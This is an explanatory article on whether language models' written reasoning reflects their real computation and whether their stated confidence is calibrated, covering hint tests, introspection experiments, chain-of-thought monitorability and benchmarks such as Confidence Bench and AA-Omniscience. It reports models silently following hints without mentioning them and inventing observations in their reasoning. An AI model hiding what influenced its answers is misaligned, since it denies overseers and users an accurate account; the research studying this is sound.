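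One problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week and asks for the weekly total, which is 540 metres. The participant has to say which of these four sentences the model needed in order to write "Each sprint is 60 meters":

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence that repeats the figures in the problem, including the 60 metres per sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
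- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C, though most readers would probably pick B, the only option that contains the number. Without C, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find". Removing B makes little difference, presumably because the problem itself still gives the length of a sprint. The test therefore rates a sentence as unimportant whenever its information appears elsewhere, even if the solution needs that information.

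The example also shows that little may have changed. Someone who starts by finding the distance per session still needs the 60 metres one sentence later. In another question, about dance classes, the original sentence divides 16 by 4, and the new one begins the same calculation in a different form, finding 25% of 16 as 0.25 times 16.

Deleting an apparently empty phrase sometimes changes whether the model pauses to check its work. In a trace about the price of 16 glasses, the model reaches the right total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Without the opening words "Okay, let's see", it goes straight to its conclusion. Most participants did not guess that the deletion would have this effect.

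The deletion test measures what the model writes next, which can reflect wording, order or procedure. It is good evidence that people can't reconstruct, sentence by sentence, how a trace develops, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge which facts the answer depends on. To test that, researchers would have to change a fact or step and see whether the final answer changed.

Participants also did better with DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than with Qwen-3's (20.9%, below chance). This gap suggests that some models' traces are easier to follow than others, although Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal.

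### Comparing a model's account with its internal activity

A model's internal activity can sometimes reveal how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, as if looking them up in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the paths gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. This method works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

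When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. A reader can use this correct method to check the answer, but it doesn't describe the two paths the researchers found. Claude presumably learned the explanation from texts in which people explain addition, while its own method developed during training without anyone describing it.

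The model gave this explanation after solving a problem it could solve without writing anything down, so the result doesn't show that a trace written before a harder answer is equally unrelated to the computation. Anthropic also says that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model, so the computation may involve more than the two paths.

Other experiments test whether models can ever report on their internal states correctly. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity associated with a particular concept, add that pattern while the model is running, and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. They know what a correct report would be because they chose the concept.

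*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets strict conditions for counting a model's report about its internal state as introspection. The report must be accurate and depend on the state it describes. The model must not be able to infer the report from its own earlier output, since a model that had started writing about the sea could guess from the text that its internal state involved the sea. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it. The paper notes that models' reports about themselves are often inaccurate, and that some apparent introspection is confabulation.

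*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a way to rule out guessing from the text. The researchers planted a concept in the model's internal state only while it processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking about it. They fixed the wording of that part, so the text was the same with or without the concept. Under some prompts, the model's responses still carried information about whether a concept had been planted and which one it was. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports a causal link between the model's internal state and its reports by changing where in the text the researchers altered that state and testing whether the reports changed to match.

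Models do not reliably report their internal states, though. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a state associated with pain in a model. The label doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could detect it where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. But when they asked the model about the state without this training, it reported it no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

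These experiments test single states that researchers planted in the model. Answering a user who asks "why did you say that?" is much harder. A model that can sometimes name a planted concept may still be unable to say which parts of a question determined its answer.

### Invented observations and doubts that disappear

The hint test checks for omissions from the reasoning. Reasoning can also include things that were never there, and these are easiest to identify when researchers control what the model is describing. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. In each pair, one video shows how an event turns out and the other makes the outcome impossible to determine, for example by hiding a collision behind an opaque wall or stopping before tumbling dice settle.

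When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, the models recognised between 3% and 49% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, depending on the model. The researchers called the remaining confident answers confabulations and sorted about 100 from each of six models by what had gone wrong. In each model's sample, between 87% and 99% relied on something that was not in the video. For example, a model asked where a hidden ball ended up might describe watching it roll out from behind the wall. To someone reading without the video, this would look like an eyewitness account, and the argument built on it could be logical.

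Pramono and colleagues conclude that the main failure is inventing evidence, with faulty inference playing a smaller part. This certainly describes the written reasoning, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The model may have generated a false observation and drawn its answer from it, or settled on a likely answer and then generated an observation to support it. Classifying the text can't show which happened. One possible test is to remove the invented observation from the trace and see whether the answer changes.

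The reasoning traces sometimes expressed a doubt that was missing from the final answer. Such doubts were most common in the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, at 24%. Yet this version declined to answer unanswerable questions less often than the version without reasoning (29% against 38%). With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning raised its rate of declining from 34% to 49%. A trace can be worth reading even when it doesn't fully explain the answer, because a phrase like "I can't see where it lands" can alert the user to a doubt that the answer omits.

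Telling the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised the rates at which they did so to between 34% and 86%. Most models still rarely declined questions they could have answered, although Gemma 4 E4B declined about a quarter of them. The researchers also found internal signals in several models that distinguished answerable from unanswerable videos, so some of the information needed to express doubt was present before the model wrote its reply.

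### Problems that require written steps

Most results so far come from cases in which the model did not need to write down its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that traces should reveal more on hard problems because of how transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, work. A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can't return to an earlier one for more work on the same token. But if the model writes the result down, the first layer can use it when the model produces the next token. A long enough calculation in which each step depends on the previous one must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory.

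A model can add 36 and 59 in a single forward pass, so its written explanation may play no part in producing the answer. Many models can't multiply two five-digit numbers in a single pass, so if one of them writes out its reasoning and gets the product right, that reasoning must contain some of the computation.

Experiments that alter traces are consistent with this. Amii describes a 2023 study in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut off part of a trace or inserted a mistake, then had the model continue to an answer. On easy benchmarks, accuracy changed very little even when they removed the whole trace. On difficult ones, it fell sharply, especially when the mistake came early. A change in the answer is better evidence of what the answer depends on than a change in the next sentence of the trace.

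In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues applied the argument to the hint test by making some of the clues hard to use. Dhoot and Hao (2026) explain and repeat the method in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. A simple clue states the answer. A complex one might number the options from A = 0 and give the correct one as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. If X is 23 and D is 3, the remainder is 2, so the clue points to C. Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models often followed simple clues without saying so. The models chose the option a complex clue pointed to little more often than expected by chance, and when they did follow the clue, they wrote out the decoding in their reasoning.

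Dhoot and Hao found the same pattern in 11 models from six families. With simple clues, models silently chose the clue's option 3 to 38 percentage points more often than without a clue. With complex clues, the largest increase was about 5 points. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase for simple clues, but OpenAI withholds its raw traces, and the summaries may have omitted some mentions of the clue.

Dhoot and Hao acknowledge two possible explanations for the small increase for complex clues. The models may have been unable to use such clues without written reasoning, or they may have been less prone to use them at all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives more direct evidence in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It examined cases in which a model used a clue that it could not have used without written reasoning. In almost all of them, the trace contained enough information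 for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue.

An automated monitor reads every sentence, but a person skimming several pages might miss the one that matters. The reasoning also has to stay in language people can understand, and none of these experiments guarantees that it will in future models. Even a trace that contains the necessary calculation can omit why the model chose that calculation over another.

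What counts as too hard also differs between models. Dhoot and Hao measured how much each one needed its trace to decode a clue:

need for the trace = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy when answering immediately

Most of the models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could decode almost nothing without written steps. Models also often wrote out steps they could have skipped. Even when they could decode a clue without writing out steps, they concealed their use of it in fewer than 30% of cases. Dhoot and Hao suggest that training may have produced this habit, in which case different training could remove it. Pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's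 AI Security Institute.

The argument from necessary reasoning is weakest for simple influences, because a model can, without writing out any calculation, lean towards a diagnosis that a user's sister suggested. Someone who suspects this can ask again in a new conversation without the suggestion, which is a small version of the hint test.

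## Benchmarks of numerical confidence and of declining to answer

When the displayed reasoning doesn't help, a user can still ask the model how sure it is. A figure such as 95% or 40% would be easy to act on if it matched how often the model is right. The best recent models come close to this on some benchmarks but can be badly overconfident on others, so a good result on one set of questions is weak evidence of a good result on another.

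To measure calibration, researchers give a model hundreds of questions with known answers and ask for a probability with each answer. They can ask for it either with the question, before the model tries to solve it, or in a follow-up after the model answers. A program then extracts the answer and the probability from the reply, marks the answer right or wrong, and calculates scores such as the ECE and the Brier score. Mistakes can happen at any of these steps, and in one benchmark the most alarming result probably comes from how the researcher scored the probabilities.

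### A short test with one human volunteer

For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Fifty test spatial reasoning, for example by asking where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another 50 are calculations, and 50 ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The researchers intended the last 50 to be unknowable, such as one about the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times.

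Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer, who could use the internet but had only a minute per question, scored 0.105. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model, and one volunteer can't represent people in general.

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score of a guesser who is right a quarter of the time and always states 25% confidence. Even a well-calibrated model can score worse than this guesser, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 69% of the time and always states 69% is perfectly calibrated and knows far more than the guesser, yet it gets a worse score of 0.21. The guesser's outcomes are easier to predict because it is usually wrong.

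A fairer baseline for each model is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score it would have got by always stating its own average accuracy. The table compares some of the models and the volunteer with this baseline.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
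| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Of the five models that did worse than the honest guesser, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by repeating its own average. Claude Opus 4.1 did somewhat better than it would have by repeating its average. The two leaders had the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, while Opus 4.6 was better at varying its confidence to match its chances of being right. The volunteer gained the most from varying confidence and had the lowest ECE.

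Flash-Lite stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly every answer, and the answers it gave with higher confidence were hardly more likely to be right. It was one of the newest models in the test, but small. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score.

The unknowable questions were easier than intended. Models usually stated 25% confidence in their guesses, but were right much more often than that. Perhaps the models had learned which colours are common for kiosks in Madrid, or some of the wrong options were less plausible than the author thought. The volunteer answered 28% of the questions correctly, which is close to chance. The models were underconfident, which is usually less harmful than overconfidence. But because they did better than chance, this part of the benchmark doesn't measure how models behave when they have no information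 about the answer.

### Larger errors on harder questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, most of them short-answer. It has a longer record of models' stated confidence than *Confidence Bench* does. Each model gives an answer and a confidence level, and another model checks the answer against the key. The benchmark's calibration error resembles the ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

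Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, reports on its leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam* that the first models tested had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80 percentage points. By August 2025, the leading model had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50 points. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) attributes that accuracy to GPT-5. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leading model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points.

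Higher accuracy alone would have produced part of this improvement, even if the models' stated confidence had not changed. A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to the share of questions it gets wrong, so its calibration error falls as its accuracy rises.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
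| Current leader | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Current second place | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Current third place | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

The current leader has a lower calibration error than GPT-5 had, but its error is closer to what it would be if the model were always certain. The second and third models are almost equally accurate, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. So good calibration is possible on very hard questions, but users can't tell from a model's accuracy rank whether it is well calibrated. The board lists accuracy but no calibration error for some newer entries, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5.

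The earliest results also exaggerated the problem. Contributors could submit a short-answer question only if several leading models had failed it, so any confidence those models expressed was likely to be too high. Later models were not used to select the questions, but some of the answers in the key may be wrong. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* describes an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with 95% confidence looks badly overconfident.

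In the same article, results from February 2026 show calibration errors of 46 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same two models led *Confidence Bench*, with average gaps of 7 and 9 percentage points. The two benchmarks calculate the error differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. *Confidence Bench* has four options per question and a prompt that specifies what confidence to give for a guess. An open question on an obscure subject comes with no indication that 25% or 5% might be a sensible figure. People's questions to chatbots are usually open too, although most are far easier than these.

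### Forecasts of real events

A model may have seen the answers to a public benchmark during training. To avoid this, Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events in areas such as sport, politics and business. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025, the latest date covered by any of the models' training data.

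Nel reports that every model was overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at great length, was the worst at 0.395. When GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 90% or more, it was reportedly right only 34% of the time.

This result is probably a scoring artefact. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer, then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that was 95% sure an event would not happen should have answered "no" and given the number 5. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose. The scoring treated "no, 95" as a forecast that the event was 95% likely. If the event didn't happen, the squared error, which the Brier score averages, was 0.90 instead of less than 0.01.

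The published counts support this explanation. The answers listed as accurate across all of GPT-5.2's confidence groups add up to 121, which is the number of events that happened. The model's answers were right 196 times. Another table in the paper shows that about 28% of its answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong, not 66%.

The other models seem to have misread the prompt less often. The table compares how many times each one answered "no" with how many numbers below 50 it gave. Average confidence is confidence in the model's own answer, counting both 5 and 95 as 95%, so it doesn't depend on how the model read the prompt.

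| Model | Answered "no" | Numbers below 50 | Reported ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

The models were still overconfident, with average confidence between 4.5 and 16 percentage points above their accuracy. Opus 4.5 was the least overconfident. The gap for GPT-5.2 was about 15 points rather than 40, slightly smaller than Qwen's. Opus 4.5 was also the only model with a better Brier score than a forecaster who gave every event a 40% chance, the share of events that happened. The other models might also have beaten that forecaster if the scoring had used the apparent meaning of their numbers.

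Even Opus 4.5 was wrong on 21% of the forecasts it made with more than 90% confidence. It made few such forecasts, so the exact error rate is uncertain.

### Confidence before and after an attempt

People often judge better whether they can solve a problem after trying it, and *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested whether the same is true of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem without attempting it. It then worked through the problem step by step, and finally saw its own answer and estimated the chance that it was right. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

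| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

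Attempting the questions before stating confidence made little difference to calibration on trivia, where there is usually nothing to work out. It helped both Claude and GPT-5.4 on mathematics. Claude's confidence before trying a problem did not predict whether it would solve it, but its confidence afterwards was quite a good guide to whether it had. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 became much better calibrated and Claude became much worse. Kale suggests that writing out an argument sometimes makes a model falsely certain.

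The length limit may also have affected the logic results. Kale capped each output at 450 tokens, while current models can write tens of thousands before answering. A difficult puzzle could easily need more than 450, so some answers may have stopped before reaching a conclusion, leaving the model to rate an unfinished argument.

Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers by the kind of mistake. Answers with made-up facts or misused theorems had the highest confidence, averaging 84% before the attempt and 76% after it. Answers with faulty reasoning but no invented facts had the lowest. This fits the concern that confabulated answers come with no warning, but the result is partly due to how the categories were defined. An answer counted as made up only if it presented its inventions confidently, while one that openly hedged between alternatives counted as a gap in knowledge. Sorting the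 mistakes by whether the facts were real, regardless of tone, and then comparing confidence would be more informative.

Confidence was less reliable on local knowledge. Kale's team of native Marathi speakers wrote 201 questions from regional news in Marathi, a language of western India. One asks in which part of the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree felling in 2022. On these questions, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.287 and Claude 0.255, compared with 0.194 and 0.077 on English trivia. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.62. Translating the trivia questions into Marathi had much less effect, so the language was probably not the main difficulty. Kale acknowledges that the local questions differed in other ways. Still, someone asking about a small town or a minor historical figure should probably trust a stated 90% less than someone asking for a capital city.

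### Whether longer reasoning helps

The papers appear to disagree about whether longer reasoning improves calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that it does, Nel reports that it makes calibration worse, and Kale's results vary by subject and model. But only ffrench-Constant and colleagues varied how much reasoning the same model did.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Accuracy also rose slightly between low and standard, which could explain roughly a third of the improvement. The differences in ECE were smaller than the variation between runs. So a moderate amount of reasoning may have helped GPT-5 judge its answers, but there was no sign that adding more helped further.

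Nel's conclusion depends on GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.395, which the scoring inflated. Even a correct score couldn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from other differences between GPT-5.2 and other companies' models. Running GPT-5.2 on the same questions with less reasoning would have been a better test.

Kale compared confidence before and after an attempt, which shows whether having an answer to look at helps, but not whether a longer attempt is better than a short one. Evidence is also mixed on whether reasoning helps models decline unanswerable questions. In the physics videos described in the previous section, reasoning led one model to decline them more often and another less often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark in which training models to reason made them worse at declining.

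Reasoning seems most likely to help when it lets the model notice a mistake, such as when two methods of calculation give different results. When a question depends on remembering a name, a model that reasons for longer may only produce more arguments for the first name it came up with. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly, and Claude's results on logic puzzles don't fit it well. A long reasoning trace isn't a reason to believe the stated confidence at the end.

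### Small models

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each has between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark with ten options per question, the models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Each model's average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Mistral-7B, for example, was right on about 27% of the questions and stated an average confidence of roughly 98%.

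The models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than the probabilities they assigned to their answer letters. For Mistral-7B, the ECE was 0.125 with these internal probabilities and 0.707 with the stated numbers. The stated confidence therefore omitted information about uncertainty that was available inside the model. An app that runs a small model on the user's device could show the internal probability instead, although this is simplest when the answer is a single letter.

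The gap of 60 to 78 points applies only to this benchmark. On four easier tests, such as judging whether a film review is positive, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than the internal probabilities and sometimes worse. The models' confidence seems to have stayed high when the questions became too difficult for them, as it did for much stronger models on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

The models sometimes gave no usable confidence number. With one wording of the question, Mistral-7B almost never gave one on three of the five tests, but it usually did with other wordings. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore asked for confidence in two ways, as a decimal between 0 and 1 and as a percentage. All five models were overconfident on MMLU-Pro in both formats.

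They also found a fault in their own scoring. When they told models to reason before answering science questions, accuracy appeared to fall to between 10% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program had looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. A more thorough search of the same replies gave accuracies between 47% and 71%. If they had used the first scores to measure calibration, they would have counted many confident, correct answers as serious errors. This fault and the one in Nel's experiment would both have made models look more overconfident than they were, so an extreme calibration error is a good reason to check some of the original replies.

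### When the model may decline

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer, which saves the user from interpreting a number. Most tests of knowledge score a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only improve a model's score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, instead adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for declining. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software.

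Under these rules, a model with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, from answering, so it should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong and decline otherwise. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was slightly above zero.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so these two figures give the rest:

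wrong answers = 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions

Fable 5.2 did not get the remaining 21% of questions right. It answered 12% of all questions wrongly, and declined or gave a partial answer on the other 9%. Dividing 12 by 21 gives 57%, which Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate". Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be between about 51% and 63%.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 57% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of its answers were false. Leaving out partial answers, it was wrong on 12 of every 91 questions it answered, or about 13%.

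Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 4%. Because it gives so few wrong answers, its net score is close to its accuracy. That score isn't among the three highest, so the model answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. It must therefore know less than Fable 5.2 or decline more questions that it could have answered. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, although it is a tiny model that can hold far less factual knowledge.

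The table shows why a low hallucination rate can mean different things. The first row uses Fable 5.2's scores. The other two combine the published hallucination rates of 4% and 8% with accuracies invented for illustration: 60% for a cautious large model and 5% for a tiny one.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are false |
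|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Cautious large model | 60 | 1.6 | 38.4 | 58.4 | 4% | 3% |
| Cautious tiny model | 5 | 7.6 | 87.4 | −2.6 | 8% | 60% |

The tiny model in this example has a much lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, but most of the answers it gives are false. It declines so often that its many errors make up only a small share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A model that answered 99 questions correctly and one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The share of given answers that are false is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, though it also depends on how hard the questions are.

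With more reasoning effort, Fable 5.2 answered slightly more questions correctly but didn't get noticeably better at deciding when to decline. At the three highest-scoring settings, its accuracy was 77%, 78% and 79%, and its net scores were 64, 65 and 67. These figures imply hallucination rates between 57% and 59%, a difference that rounding could easily produce.

A refusal doesn't always mean a model lacks the answer. *Confidence Bench* had many refusals on questions about the wording of books, mostly for copyright reasons. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes refusals caused by safety rules in Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93% when the testers sent the questions it refused to Claude Opus 4.8, and 56% when they counted the refusals as failures. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5.2 with a fallback model, so some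 of the answers may have come from another model.

The choice between Fable 5.2 and a more cautious model depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. In AA-Omniscience's scoring, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1), which is 50% when *k* is 1 and 90% when *k* is 9. With the figures in the table, the cautious large model is the better choice when *k* is above about 1.8. Someone trying to remember a film title would probably still prefer Fable 5.2, because a wrong title does little harm, but a nurse looking up a maximum dose would have good reason to prefer the model that declines.

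## Experiments on certainty expressed in ordinary words

Few people ask a chatbot to give its confidence as a percentage. They judge how sure it is from words such as "probably", from how much it writes and from how exact the details are. In experiments, these cues strongly affect what people believe, although they often have little to do with whether the answer is right. Phrases of doubt can help readers when the phrases match the model's internal probabilities, but by default they often don't match.

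### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with how much readers believed them. For four-choice questions, they took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 assigned to the letters A to D, scaled them to add up to 100%, and used the highest as the model's confidence. For trivia questions, they showed a small version of GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true".

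The models then wrote explanations of their answers. Participants read each question and explanation, without seeing the model's internal confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most knew too little about the subjects to judge the answers themselves. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

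The table compares the models' internal confidence with readers' estimates. "Matched" refers to explanations whose wording fitted the internal confidence.

| | ECE, model | ECE, readers, default | ECE, readers, matched | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers, default | AUROC, readers, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
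| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities were much better. Readers also believed the models far too often on the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-4o, readers were almost as well calibrated as the model, but the gap between readers and the internal probabilities in separating right answers from wrong ones was the largest of the three models.

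The researchers tested other wording by telling the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. Readers' confidence rose with each step. The researchers then kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65%, and "sure" matched anything above 75%. In these judgements, the calibration gap between readers and GPT-3.5 fell from 0.160 to 0.046, and the discrimination gap fell from 0.162 to 0.057.

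These figures are somewhat optimistic because nobody used a model whose wording always matched its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the average ECE was 0.203 and the average AUROC was 0.649, so the improvement was a little over half of that in the table. Matched wording also helped in a further experiment with different instructions.

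On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers. Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped participants judge the model but did not make their own answers more accurate. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Outside an experiment, someone who doubts an answer can look it up.

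Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it invent reasons for doubt. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer is that they then have the same velocity. When told to be unsure, GPT-3.5 chose this answer but wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### The effect of length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. Readers were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the third version.

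The longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Both figures are low partly because the statements of certainty were assigned without regard to the model's confidence. These readers mostly couldn't check the steps, and they seem to have found the answers more believable because the explanations were longer.

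### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether expressions of doubt reduce overreliance. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of those answers were wrong. In one group, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". Everyone could search the internet.

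| Group | Participants right when the AI was right | Participants right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 88.7% | 40.1% |

Within each group, people rejected more wrong answers when the AI expressed doubt, but they also rejected more right ones. First-person doubt raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.9% to 89.2% when the AI was right. Impersonal doubt raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. Comparing the groups with each other instead suggests that doubt reduced overreliance without this drawback.

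As with two-sided explanations, whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be right. With these figures, first-person doubt helps on average when that chance is below about 69%, and impersonal doubt when it is below about 57%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, and they treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Still, a model that adds "I'm not sure" to answers that are 95% likely to be right would probably do more harm than good. The experiment assigned doubt at random, so the doubt was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong.

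First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 when the system expressed no doubt. This could discourage companies from adding first-person doubt, even where it would help people.

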